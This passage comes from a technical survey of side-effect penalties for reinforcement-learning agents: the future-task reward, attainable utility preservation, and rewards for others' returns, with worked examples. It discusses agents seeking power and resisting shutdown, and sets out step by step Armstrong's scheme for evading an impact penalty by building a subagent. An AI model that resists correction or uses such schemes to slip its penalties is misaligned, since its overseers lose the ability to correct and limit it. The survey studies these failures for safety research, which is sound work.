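Comparing the states in which a task could end would get closer to what the future-task reward needs. Let $c_i$ stand for $p_i w_i$. A common model of noisy choice then gives the probability that the owner prefers ending $A$ to ending $B$:

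$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_i c_i \left[V_i^*(A) - V_i^*(B)\right]\right)}$$

If the agent can calculate the values $V_i^*$, only the weights $c_i$ are unknown, and it can fit them to the owner's choices. Suppose that in ending $A$ the agent can still put flowers in the vase but can't reach the garden, and in ending $B$ it can reach the garden but can't put flowers in the vase. If she chooses $A$ 73% of the time, and each ability has a value of 1 where it is available, then the weight on the flowers is about 1 higher than the weight on the garden. This is an extrapolation from existing methods, and none of the experiments above tests it. The owner would also have to judge each ending by what it makes possible and ignore how pleasant it looks.

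Recent work improves how agents learn from people but doesn't take this step. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds people's reasons to their comparisons. When the learned reward had a small weight, adding reasons and limiting erratic rewards together raised task success from 66.7% to 78.3%. The average distance from obstacles rose from 1.82 to 1.99, which is within the reported margins. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses a driving simulator, with a neural network standing in for the human supervisor. It pairs the action the supervisor took at each intervention with the action it replaced. The agent performed poorly when trained without the rejected actions, so it evidently needed to learn what to avoid as well as what to copy.

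Methods that rely on questions also need an agent that asks them. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained language-model agents learned to ask which contact a request meant when this was unclear.

### Forecasting the next task

Work on household robots comes closest to the formula for the future-task reward, but its purpose is to save time. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, have a robot choose the final state $s$ of its current task to minimize

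$$V_s^*(s_0) + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\, V_{\tau'}^*(s)$$

Here $V$ is a cost, so the formula adds the cost of the current task to the expected cost of the next. A robot clearing the dining table might put a plate in the sink rather than on the nearer desk, because someone will probably want it washed. In a simulated world of movable blocks, planning this way reduced total cost by 5%. Letting the robot rearrange the blocks before it had any task reduced cost by 11%. Krakovna and colleagues would count that rearranging as interference, since it serves no current task.

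A task's cost also has no upper limit if the task becomes impossible, so an agent following the formula would never use the last egg, however unlikely anyone is to want it. With discounted values, the penalty for losing a task is at most that task's share of $F$.

Dhakal and colleagues wrote $P$ by hand, with 20 to 25 tasks for each environment. *Anticipate & Act* (2025) uses language models to predict the next household tasks and passes them to a conventional planner. In a simulated home, this cut execution time by 31% and plan length by 12%. Such predictions could supply $p_i$, but the tests measured efficiency, not damage. *Anticipate & Collab* (2024) compares language models' predictions with those of 11 people. This comparison checks whether the predictions seem sensible, but not whether they cover a rare emergency.

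One could ask a language model which abilities a household most needs to keep. That would provide a guess at $w_i$, but this idea is untested. The agent would still need to work out which of its actions destroy those abilities, and *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) warns that a language model able to state a workable plan can't necessarily anticipate how the environment will change.

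### The circularity objection

If an agent could learn people's values well enough to choose the right future tasks, it could pursue those values directly, and the future-task reward would be unnecessary. Krakovna similarly asked, in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), whether measuring side effects is useful or whether agents can just learn to avoid them with people in the loop.

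The objection is right if knowledge is perfect. With imperfect knowledge, a learned task distribution may still be accurate enough to prevent damage even when it is too rough to direct the agent's actions.

In the vase room, with an idle baseline and a weight $\beta$ of 3.2, the robot goes around the vase whenever its estimate of the share of goals that need the vase is between 0.1 and 1. If the true share is 0.5, it still does so when its estimate is five times too low. By contrast, an agent that pursues learned values directly has to rank everything it could do, so it tends to choose outcomes whose value it overestimates. If 100 outcomes are equally good and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, it will overestimate the outcome it chooses by about 2.5 units on average.

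In a deterministic world, the baseline also limits the harm from overestimating a task's weight. The agent gets no extra reward for being more able than the reference agent, so the error gives it no reason to do the task. It will just be too careful with whatever the task requires. RLSP has no such limit, and Shah and colleagues worry that their robot may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

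Tests of RLSP provide the most direct evidence for the reply. When RLSP overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it still inferred correctly what the robot shouldn't do, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that she cares about it. But it got worse at inferring what the robot should do, such as collect apples for her, because someone who wanted apples would have picked more than two in 100 steps. These results come from a few hand-built gridworlds with a simulated Alice, and underestimating the time made the inferences worse in general.

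The feedback experiments offer weaker support. Asking people to grade the harm of disapproved actions worked about as well as asking only whether they approved, so it may not be necessary to know exactly how important each task is, at least when there are only two grades of harm. Zhang and colleagues note that rough approximations make their robot's questions less useful but don't make the robot less safe. However, the robot stays safe because it treats everything unknown as locked, and a future-task reward with a poor $F$ has no such rule.

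The reply also doesn't cover things the agent has failed to notice. If the learned distribution gives no weight to goals with an intact vase, no value of $\beta$ will protect the vase, as with the one Alice never walked past. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping part of the distribution uniform. If a fifth of the weight were spread evenly over the four goals in the vase room, goals that need the vase would get at least 10% of the total, which is enough for the robot to go around it when $\beta$ is 3.2. The designer would still need a description that includes the vase.

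Krakovna and colleagues also suggest using their reward as a prior for one that the agent learns from people. They doubt that an agent can learn to avoid side effects reliably from oversight alone, because success depends on how varied the supervised situations are and how well the agent generalizes from them. Starting with a general reward for keeping future tasks possible might reduce the feedback it needs. They did not test this either. A test could give two agents the same small amount of feedback, let one pursue the learned values directly and the other use them only to weight future tasks, and count the side effects each one causes.

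## Whose ability is preserved, the agent's or the human's

Even if the task distribution $F(i)$ were learned perfectly and described the tasks people want done, the future-task reward would still depend on $V_i^*(s)$, which measures how well the agent, rather than a human, could do them.

Suppose a household robot has used the only key to the storeroom and must now decide what to do with it. It could return the key to its usual hook by the door, leave it on a high shelf that nobody else in the house can reach, or keep it in its gripper. The only future task is opening the storeroom, which people will in fact want. The robot would need three steps to do this with the key on the hook, two with it on the shelf, and one with it in the gripper. A person would need three steps with the key on the hook. A reference agent that had stood idle would also need three. The discount factor $\gamma$ is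 0.9.

| Where the key ends up | Robot's value | Robot's value with an idle baseline | Change that AUP penalizes | Person's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| High shelf | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Gripper | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the future-task reward is higher if the robot keeps the key. An idle baseline removes that preference but leaves the robot indifferent between the three places, so it will choose whichever is quickest. AUP penalizes leaving the key on the shelf or in the gripper, but only because both bring the key closer to the robot. If the shelf were as far from the robot as the hook, the penalty for using it would be zero and the person would still be locked out.

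The person could ask the robot to fetch the key. Krakovna and colleagues assume something like this, since in their model the agent does the next task. If the robot is available with probability $a$, and asking takes no time, the shelf is worth $0.81a$ to the person and the hook is worth 0.729, so the shelf is better for her only if the robot is available more than 90% of the time. The robot's ability is a fair substitute for hers when the robot is nearly always on, unoccupied and obedient. But the shelf also gives her a new reason not to switch the robot off, because she would lose access to the storeroom too.

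### Gathering resources and resisting correction

Keys, money and tools make many tasks easier, so they raise the average of $V_i^*$ under almost any task distribution. An agent that earns a reward for this average has a reason to collect them even if its current task requires none, and people can't use what it has taken. Shutdown lowers every $V_i^*$ to zero. If the agent's score is 0.8 while it is running and $\beta$ is 2, it loses 1.6 by being shut down, more than the reward of 1 for carrying the box.

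Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that similar incentives exist without any added reward. In a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids deactivation. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, staying on lets a patient agent choose among nine others, and each of the ten has an independent random reward. Shutdown is then best for only one reward function in ten. The thesis extends the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal, and finds that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake.

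The future-task reward adds to this problem. An agent that only has to carry a box gains little from a drawer full of keys, but the added reward gives it a reason to value every key. Turner and colleagues see the same danger in the delayed specification game, where the agent has an incentive to raise its average optimal value. They warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent those people from correcting it so that it can best pursue its present objective.

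An idle baseline removes the reward for hoarding keys, because the reference agent has hoarded none. But it doesn't penalize hoarding, so an agent will still take the keys if they speed up its task. AUP does penalize the gain in ability, because it uses the absolute value of the change. In the earlier gridworld tests, AUP kept agents from disabling their off switch.

Turner and colleagues also tried AUP without the absolute value, so the agent was penalized for a net gain in ability and received a small bonus for a net loss. In the Options and Damage gridworlds, it followed the same policy as the ordinary AUP agent before the reward was known. This is odd in Options, where pushing the box into the corner should earn the bonus, and they do not explain it.

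Penalizing the agent's gains is supposed to protect people indirectly. If the agent is no more powerful than it would have been by default, people should be able to do roughly what they could have done without it. This is plausible when an agent takes over a power station, because it gains control that people lose. But in the example of the key on the high shelf, the robot's ability changes by 0.081 and the person's by 0.729.

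### The subagent objection

AUP limits the power of only the agent whose values appear in the formula. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues that a capable agent could evade this limit by building another agent.

In his gridworld, a robot earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward, which pays when any robot reaches a red button, and depends on how quickly the original robot could earn it. Parts for a second robot, the *subagent*, lie nearby. With a stepwise baseline, the original robot can proceed as follows:

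1. It assembles the subagent without legs. It could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to do anything that serves the original robot's aims.
3. It attaches the legs. The subagent can't get in the way during its two idle turns, so the original robot's attainable value still hasn't changed.
4. It does nothing from then on, which keeps the stepwise penalty at zero whatever the subagent does.

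Rollouts only partly solve this. If they assume a policy other than inaction, the robot can program the subagent to protect the robot's attainable value whenever the robot follows that policy, and to act freely otherwise. The robot then stands still, which frees the subagent. The trick fails if the rollouts assume inaction, as they did in the version of AUP that passed all five gridworld tests, because the imagined robot also stands still and the subagent can't distinguish it from the real one. Armstrong treats this case as equivalent to a baseline of inaction from the start, though a commenter disputed this.

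With inaction from the start, the result depends on which changes the penalty counts:

- **Gains only.** The original robot can't take a short route past the red button, because being near the button would make it more able to press it. It stays where it is and sends the subagent along that route. The subagent still can't press the red button without causing a penalty, but it can go right up to it.
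- **Losses only.** A subagent doesn't help. If the robot gives away its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty, unless the subagent obeys its orders. In that case the robot has kept its ability.
- **Both.** The subagent must obey, but slowly enough that the original robot's attainable value never changes.

So an agent can use a subagent to become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. Armstrong concludes that the objection undermines AUP much more than relative reachability. The future-task reward with a reference agent also counts only losses and does not limit the agent's power, so it should withstand the objection too.

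The agent can also reduce its penalty without a second robot. In another of Armstrong's examples, it makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then walk straight past the red button without ever being able to turn towards the button. AUP's penalty depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can reduce it by ruling out actions it never meant to take.

One commenter traced the loophole to the comparison with inaction. Without that comparison, the agent would have a reason to stop any person from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal, since the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. The commenter likened the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and expected that a robust measure would need details of the particular environment. Turner replied that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments, and that impact measurement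 doesn't need a concept of responsibility. The SafeLife results support his claim about scaling, but those experiments did not examine whether an agent would build a helper to escape the penalty.

A designer could instead use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. The agent would then have no reason to build a subagent that avoids the penalty by keeping the agent from getting better at its task. But the agent can still avoid the penalty through careful timing. Suppose it programs the subagent to waste a turn if finished on schedule, and to start immediately if finished one turn late. Pausing for a turn then loses no reward, so continuing to build looks no better than doing nothing, and the agent incurs no penalty. This version also no longer protects the vase, because breaking it doesn't make the robot any worse at carrying boxes.

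Armstrong worked out these strategies by hand rather than training an agent to find them. They require an agent that can build and program other machines, so they are not a threat in a simple environment such as a room with one box. However, AUP was meant to limit the power of agents that do have those skills.

### Rewarding the agent for what others can achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own future ability with the returns that others can expect. The acting agent first works alone until it reaches a terminal state. Other agents then act, each following a fixed policy. The acting agent doesn't know exactly what they want, so it has a set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. Its reward is

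$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for its own task. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of its own reward and of everyone else's. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ it ignores other people, and with $\alpha_1 = 0$ it ignores its own task reward.

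In the storeroom example, returning the key to the hook adds $0.9 \times 0.729\,\alpha_2$, or about $0.66\,\alpha_2$, while the shelf and the gripper add nothing. The robot therefore returns the key unless the extra walking subtracts more than that.

Each $V$ can belong to a different person, describe one of several goals that a single person might have, or combine the returns of a group. $V$ also needn't assume that people act optimally. If the robot leaves the key in a low drawer where the person would never think to look, her optimal value is positive but her expected return is zero. Her expected return is the better measure of the robot's effect on her.

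*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, the workshop version of the paper by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, shows that the future-task reward is a special case of its own formula when $\gamma = 1$. In this case, $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = \beta$, and each $V$ is the acting agent's own optimal value for one of the goals, with probability $F(i)$. Because $\gamma = 1$, the factor $D$ is zero until the task ends, so both formulas give a reward only in the terminal state. With discounting they differ, because the future-task reward also gives a small reward at earlier steps.

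The two papers also replace the average with other quantities:

| Variant | Quantity added in the terminal state, before discounting |
|---|---|
| Worst case | $\alpha_2 \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$ |
| No credit for improvements | $\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$ |
| Separate weight for each person | $\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$ |
| Worst-off person | $\min_i\; \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$ |
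| Skills people can still start | $\alpha_2 \sum_I P(I)\, \mathbb{1}[s' \in I]$ |

In the last row, $I$ is the set of states from which someone can start a particular skill, such as collecting a parcel. This variant needs only a list of skills and the conditions for starting them, not value functions.

When returns are positive, raising a person's coefficient in the formula for the worst-off person can make the agent stop attending to them. Suppose two people can expect returns of 10 and 8, so the agent attends to the second. If the designer doubles the second person's coefficient to show more concern, their weighted return becomes 16, and the agent attends to the first person instead. The coefficients work as intended only when returns are negative, as they mostly are in the experiments.

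Klassen and McIlraith had already considered other agents' abilities in *symbolic planning*, where a program uses an explicit model to search for a sequence of actions that achieves a stated goal. A planner in the storeroom could check, for each place it might leave the key, whether the person would still have a plan for opening the door.

When people and the agent act at the same time, counting other people's returns only at the end misses harm done along the way. A robot that carries a shared hammer all day and puts it back in the evening leaves nothing wrong in the final state, even though no one else could use the hammer that day. To handle this case, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent, at every step, a weighted share of the rewards that others receive.

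The terminal reward can also discourage the agent from finishing. If the others' expected returns are negative, the agent can avoid having them added to its reward by never finishing. The paper proves that an optimal agent will still finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy always reaches a terminal state.

### Experiments with shared kitchens and keys

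In a small simulated kitchen, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three agents: one with no added reward, one that considered its own ability to do the next agent's task, and one that considered the next agent's expected return. Each cell lists the acting agent's extra steps, then the next agent's.

| Scenario | No added reward | Own ability | Next agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 / impossible | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
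| Peanut | 0 / impossible | 1 / impossible | 2 / 0 |
| Salt | 0 / impossible | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Cookies | 0 / 0 | 1 / −2 | 1 / −2 |

In the salad scenario, the agent only has to close the fridge to keep the food from spoiling. Both agents with an added reward close it, because the two agents who might cook next have the same needs. In the peanut scenario, their needs differ. The acting agent only needs the kitchen cleaned, which takes one step, but the next agent has an allergy and can't cook until someone has disinfected the kitchen, which takes two steps. In the salt scenario, a tall agent that considers only its own ability puts the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter agent after it needs an extra step.

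In another test, similar to the storeroom, one of five agents may later need a key to collect a parcel, and the acting agent doesn't know which one. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, the acting agent left the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five could enter. With $\alpha_2 = 5$, it chose a room open to four, and with $\alpha_2 = 25$, it walked to a common area open to all. Including the fifth agent adds $0.2\,\alpha_2$, so at $\alpha_2 = 5$ it is worth only one step of walking. Averaging over people can therefore leave one of them with nothing if helping that person is inconvenient.

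In a larger gridworld, two agents worked at the same time and needed the same key to make a box. The acting agent returned the key once $\alpha_2$ exceeded about 0.011, because returning it lowered its own reward by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90. When $\alpha_2$ was above 1, the acting agent waited and let the other go first. Its own reward fell from −25 to −33 and the other's rose from −33 to −25, so the total didn't change. In a version where the agents took turns, the first agent hauled wood and a hammer for the second when the coefficients were high, even though it lost more reward doing so than the second agent would have lost fetching them.

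The acting agent in these tests usually knew the next agent's value function exactly, and otherwise had only a few possibilities to consider. The experiments therefore show how the formula performs when given correct information about other people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to obtain a realistic distribution.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, contrast protecting an environment with helping someone in it more sharply. Their agent must reach a goal in a gridworld containing large vats, one of which may have a person trapped inside. In one layout, an agent with only the task reward freed the person in 98.7% of episodes because it smashed the occupied vat to take a shortcut. Adding a side-effect penalty based on the agent's own values cut the rescue rate to 0.3%, because the agent walked around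 the vat. Adding a second term, for which the agent imagined itself in the person's place, raised the rate to 99.8%.

Imagining itself in the person's place works in the vat example because the agent can get trapped in a vat too. But a tall robot that imagined itself in a shorter person's place would still see nothing wrong with the high shelf, because the robot can reach it.

### Preserving people's ability and increasing it

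The agent in the cookies scenario turned on the oven for whoever came next. Its own task didn't require this, so Krakovna and colleagues would call it interference. The average in the formula rewards doing favours as well as avoiding harm. If the robot in the storeroom example left the key on the person's desk, one step from the door, her value would rise from 0.729 to 0.9, and the robot would receive more reward than by using the hook.

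The variant that gives no credit for improvements removes this extra reward, because it counts her value only up to what it was at the start. In one experiment, six agents share a doll, and each enters by a different door. An agent using the average moved the doll closer to most of the others, while an agent using the worst case moved it to reduce the longest distance. An agent given no credit for improvements left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of them. An agent that considered only its own ability left the doll by its own door.

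This variant still permits some harm. A single $V$ may cover everything a person cares about, so the robot could break her mug and offset the loss by moving her key closer. Listing her goals as separate value functions would prevent this trade, since the robot would still be penalized for breaking the mug but get no credit for moving the key.

Considering other people's returns also changes the sushi example. An agent that wants to preserve its own options takes the dish off the belt, but the diner can expect a higher return if the dish arrives. An agent that gives enough weight to the diner's return leaves the dish alone without needing an idle baseline. However, the agent has to know that the diner is there and wants to eat.

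A more general way to help is to increase the person's empowerment, the measure of control over the environment described earlier in the comparison of penalties. Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed this in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that an assistant that tried to maximize an estimate of the human's empowerment sometimes did better than assistants that tried to infer the human's goal. This makes sense when the goal is hard to guess, because clearing a blocked corridor helps a person wherever she is going.

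But empowerment counts a person's options regardless of which ones matter to her, the same fault that let the broken vase go unnoticed in the sushi swap. If the robot locks the room where she keeps her medicine and opens the attic instead, her empowerment doesn't change.

### Where the human version can fail

People can want incompatible things. In one of the gridworlds, three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. When the acting agent gave the owner's loss no weight, it crossed the garden. With a weight of 1, it went around. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which also forced the third agent to take the longer path.

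The fence is worthwhile once 20 times the coefficient exceeds 50 plus the points the third agent loses by taking a detour, so the coefficient has to be somewhat above 2.5. But an owner who claimed to lose 60 points instead of 20 could get the fence with a coefficient of 1, as long as the third agent lost fewer than 10 points. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognize that different agents' rewards may have very different scales, that coefficients that correct for this may be hard to find, and that someone could set the coefficients to make the agent harm people. Preserving the agent's own ability would at least not require people to bargain.

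People would rather lose some abilities. Suppose a woman who is giving up smoking asks the robot to throw away her cigarettes. Throwing them away reduces what she can do, so a robot that maximizes her empowerment has a reason to keep them. A designer using the formula with expected returns could give no weight to the value function of the person who wants a cigarette. That is a judgement about which of her wishes should count, and it is much more troubling if the robot makes it without her asking.

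The robot also needs accurate information about what people can do. Suppose it assigns probability $h$ to the person being able to reach the high shelf, and she would then need two steps to open the storeroom. The shelf is worth $0.81h$ to her and the hook 0.729, so averaging favours the hook unless the robot is more than 90% sure she can reach the shelf. Uncertainty about her abilities therefore makes the robot more careful here, but it loses this caution if it is confident and wrong. For example, a robot that assumes everybody is built like itself will preserve its own ability instead of hers.

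Preserving the human's ability gives an agent a direct reason to accept correction. If people may want to switch the agent off, disabling the switch lowers the value function for that goal. If the goal has a probability of 0.05 and a value of 1, the loss is $0.05\,\alpha_2$ before discounting, and the loss remains if a subagent disables the switch instead. But this is one term among many, and the agent might decide that people are better off with it running. The experiments that considered others only after the acting agent had finished could not test this, because by then no agent was running.

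## How strong the penalty should be, and when the agent stops acting

A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues objected that an agent would never use its eggs for breakfast if it might need them later for a cake. Someone might want any scarce resource later, so the agent could end up in "analysis paralysis" and do nothing.

With the future-task reward, the agent still takes an action that rules out some future tasks if the reward for its current task exceeds the weighted penalty. Suppose a kitchen has one egg, an omelette earns a reward of 1, and a tenth of the future tasks need the egg. Ignoring discounting, cooking lowers the future-task reward by 0.1 before weighting, so the agent cooks if the penalty weight $\beta$ is below 10. If half of the future tasks need the egg, it cooks only if $\beta$ is below 2.

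An agent can still end up idle because the penalty weight is too large. It can also end up idle because the task uses up so many scarce resources that no weight makes the agent both willing to act and careful, or because the environment is so sensitive that any movement counts as a large change. Lowering the weight fixes the first problem, but in the other two cases it may only make the agent act carelessly.

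### The range of useful weights

Suppose an agent can idle, follow a careful plan or follow a careless one. Its total is the task reward plus $\beta$ times the ability it keeps, measured by the score of its final state.

| Plan | Task reward | Ability kept, ordinary task | Ability kept, wasteful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Careless | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

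On the ordinary task, the careful plan beats the careless one if $0.9 + 0.72\beta > 1 + 0.50\beta$, which holds for $\beta$ above about 0.45. It beats idling if $0.9 + 0.72\beta > 0.80\beta$, which holds for $\beta$ below 11.25. The upper limit is about 25 times the lower one, so a rough guess at the weight $\beta$ is good enough.

The wasteful task uses up a lot even when the agent is careful, like a banquet that empties the pantry. The careful plan now beats the careless one only if $\beta$ is above 3.33, and beats idling only if $\beta$ is below 3. No weight satisfies both, so as $\beta$ rises, the agent switches directly from the careless plan to idling at about 3.03.

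The careful banquet earns 0.9 in reward and reduces ability by 0.30, a ratio of 3 units of reward per unit of ability lost. Switching to the careless plan adds 0.1 in reward and reduces ability by only another 0.03, a ratio of 3.33. Because the second ratio is higher, a penalty weight large enough to stop the agent from being careless also stops it from holding the banquet at all. This can happen when the unavoidable damage is large compared with the avoidable damage.

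If 0.50 and 0.47 reflected what people would lose, the careless plan would be only slightly worse and this gap would hardly matter. But the missing 0.03 might represent the loss of an heirloom that few of the future tasks involve. The designer should then correct the task distribution instead of searching for a better weight.

### Ways to set the weight

In their gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task. To apply this rule, the designer must know how much reward the task can yield but doesn't have to recognise any side effects. The result depends on what counts as completing the task. With their eight candidate weights, requiring 90% of the full reward on the ordinary task selects $\beta = 10$ and the careful plan. Requiring the full reward, as they did for agents with exact values, selects $\beta = 0.3$ and the careless plan,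 because the careful plan earns only 0.9. Requiring the full reward did no harm in their gridworlds, where agents could avoid the side effects and still earn all of it. On the wasteful task, the 90% test selects $\beta = 3$ and the careless plan, without any warning to the designer.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't careful enough. In their gridworlds, the designer knows where to start. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty equals the whole weight $\lambda$ and the net reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default, and in the box environment the side effects returned when the weight was small.

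Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, doubt that this is safe. They imagine a designer who lowers the weight a million times while the system does nothing, then skips the safe range and lands in the dangerous one on the next step. This happens on the ordinary task if the designer starts at 100 and lowers the weight by 20 each time, because the agent does nothing at 20 and is careless at 0. Halving the weight each time would reach 6.25, where the agent chooses the careful plan. On the wasteful task, no step is small enough to avoid the problem. The designer should therefore test each new weight in a simulation, since the agent may already be careless when it starts to act.

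Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a safe range may not exist for a powerful system. Even the news that it had acted could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If the system can foresee this, even a helpful action has a large impact, and the system must either do nothing or accept that impact.

Another option is to limit how much ability the agent may lose. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can replace such a limit when the penalised problem and the limited one have the same solution. The two solutions differ on the wasteful task, where requiring the agent to keep its ability at 0.48 or above selects the careful plan, which no weight could do. But the designer has to choose the minimum, and it doesn't carry over from one task to another. A minimum of 0.48 would allow the careless plan on the ordinary task, while 0.6 would rule out the banquet altogether.

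The limit also has to apply to every run. If the agent only had to keep 0.50 on average, it could follow the careless plan 91% of the time and idle otherwise. Its average reward would then be 0.909, more than the careful plan earns.

A designer could instead limit how much task reward the agent gives up, using the slack that Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed. An agent that keeps as much ability as it can while earning a task reward of at least 0.9 chooses the careful plan on both tasks. But it never declines a task, no matter how destructive, unless the designer also sets a minimum for ability.

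A designer can use reward uncertainty to calculate the weight without trial runs. In the delayed specification game, the weight is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance per step that the agent learns the true reward. This makes more precise a remark by Turner and colleagues, who loosely describe $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how wrong the written reward might be. If we treat the three plans as a single choice, an agent with this weight chooses the careful plan on the ordinary task for any $p$ between about 0.31 and 0.92. With $p = 0.1$, the weight is only 0.11 and the agent is careless. A designer who seldom corrects an agent would therefore get a less careful one, even though an unsupervised agent may do more damage before anyone notices.

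The ratio also assumes that ability and task reward are measured in the same units. If the future tasks matter ten times as much as the present one, the weight for $p = 0.1$ rises to 1.11 and the agent is careful. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight generally has to convert units too. If a designer rewards a job with 100 points instead of 1, the weight must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

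The task reward also needs a cap, because a large enough reward would outweigh even the maximum penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward when using their own penalty. In the example, the penalty is at most $0.80\,\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, a plan that destroys every future option still beats idling if its task reward is more than 8.

### Exempting the effects that the task requires

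Armstrong and Levinstein propose leaving the intended effects out of the penalty, because designers know much more about the effects they want than about the harms they want to avoid. If the score left out the 0.30 of ability that the banquet must use up, the careful plan would keep 0.80 and the careless one 0.77. The agent would then be careful at any weight above 3.33, and no weight would make it idle. The designer would still have to list what the task may use up.

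In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, a laser has to deflect an asteroid. One system calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each acts as if the other were switched off. If the other were off, the laser would miss, so each system predicts that its own answer will have almost no impact. Since both are actually on, their combined answers aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. The scheme fails if the systems are robots that can see each other working. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that exempting a system's message from the penalty does not make the message safe.

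### When any movement changes everything

An agent that crosses a room moves the air, and in a chaotic environment small differences grow. Suppose the description of the environment is so detailed that, once the agent has moved, it can never reach a state that the idle reference agent could reach. The agent then gets no credit for any future task under an idle baseline, however careful it is. On the ordinary task, the ability kept falls from 0.72 to 0 for the careful plan and from 0.50 to 0 for the careless plan. The agent chooses the careless plan if $\beta$ is below 1.25 and stays idle if $\beta$ is above 1.25.

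Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for impact penalties in general. They consider it serious when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for almost every task. Sensitivity to an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, matters much less, because penalizing that action hardly interferes with normal work.

Even a gridworld where nothing else moves can have a mild version of this problem. Turner and colleagues found that a low discount factor $\gamma$ penalized movement substantially. With $\gamma = 0.5$, stepping from one square away from a goal to two squares away lowers the value of reaching that goal from 0.5 to 0.25. With $\gamma = 0.996$, their default, the same step lowers it by about 0.004.

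Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is a coarse description of the world. They would record millions or even billions of broad and varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds with the same values as identical. The description then ignores the positions of atoms, but a system could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of the quantities. One version of their penalty is

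$$R = \max_w \big|\, P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \,\big|$$

where $V_w$ is the list of recorded values in world $w$, $X$ means that the system was switched on, and $\neg X$ that it was not.

This version can miss very large changes. Suppose a million combinations of values are equally likely with the system off, and a million others are equally likely with it on. Then $R$ is only one in a million, even though none of the original combinations can still occur. Comparing the probabilities for each quantity separately would detect many such changes.

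Using probabilities also avoids penalizing the system for chaotic effects it couldn't predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. If the system couldn't have predicted this, each candidate's chances were the same whichever breakfast it made, so the choice carries no penalty. But if the system could predict the voter's reaction, the predicted winner would depend on the breakfast, and the system would incur the largest possible penalty.

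Lindner and colleagues point out that better prediction makes an agent more inclined to do nothing. They advise against limiting an agent's predictions, because the agent needs them to avoid side effects. Instead, the penalty has to distinguish the changes people mind from those they don't.

### Inaction in trained agents

Some experiments found a gradual trade-off between avoiding side effects and performing the task well. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found that simple impact penalties almost always lowered performance and that no single penalty weight was clearly best. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) trained agents to choose doses in simulated drug trials, with a small penalty for toxic reactions. The penalty reduced the share of patients counted as unsafe from 0.32–0.36 to 0.18, but it also raised the rate of needless early stopping from less than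 0.01 to 0.035, and the agents chose the correct dose slightly less often.

Penalties have caused more complete failure in language models. In the *RLVP* experiment, a model learning to prove theorems was trained only with a penalty for each failed proof step, and its task success fell to zero. Because success earned no reward, the penalty weight was in effect infinite.

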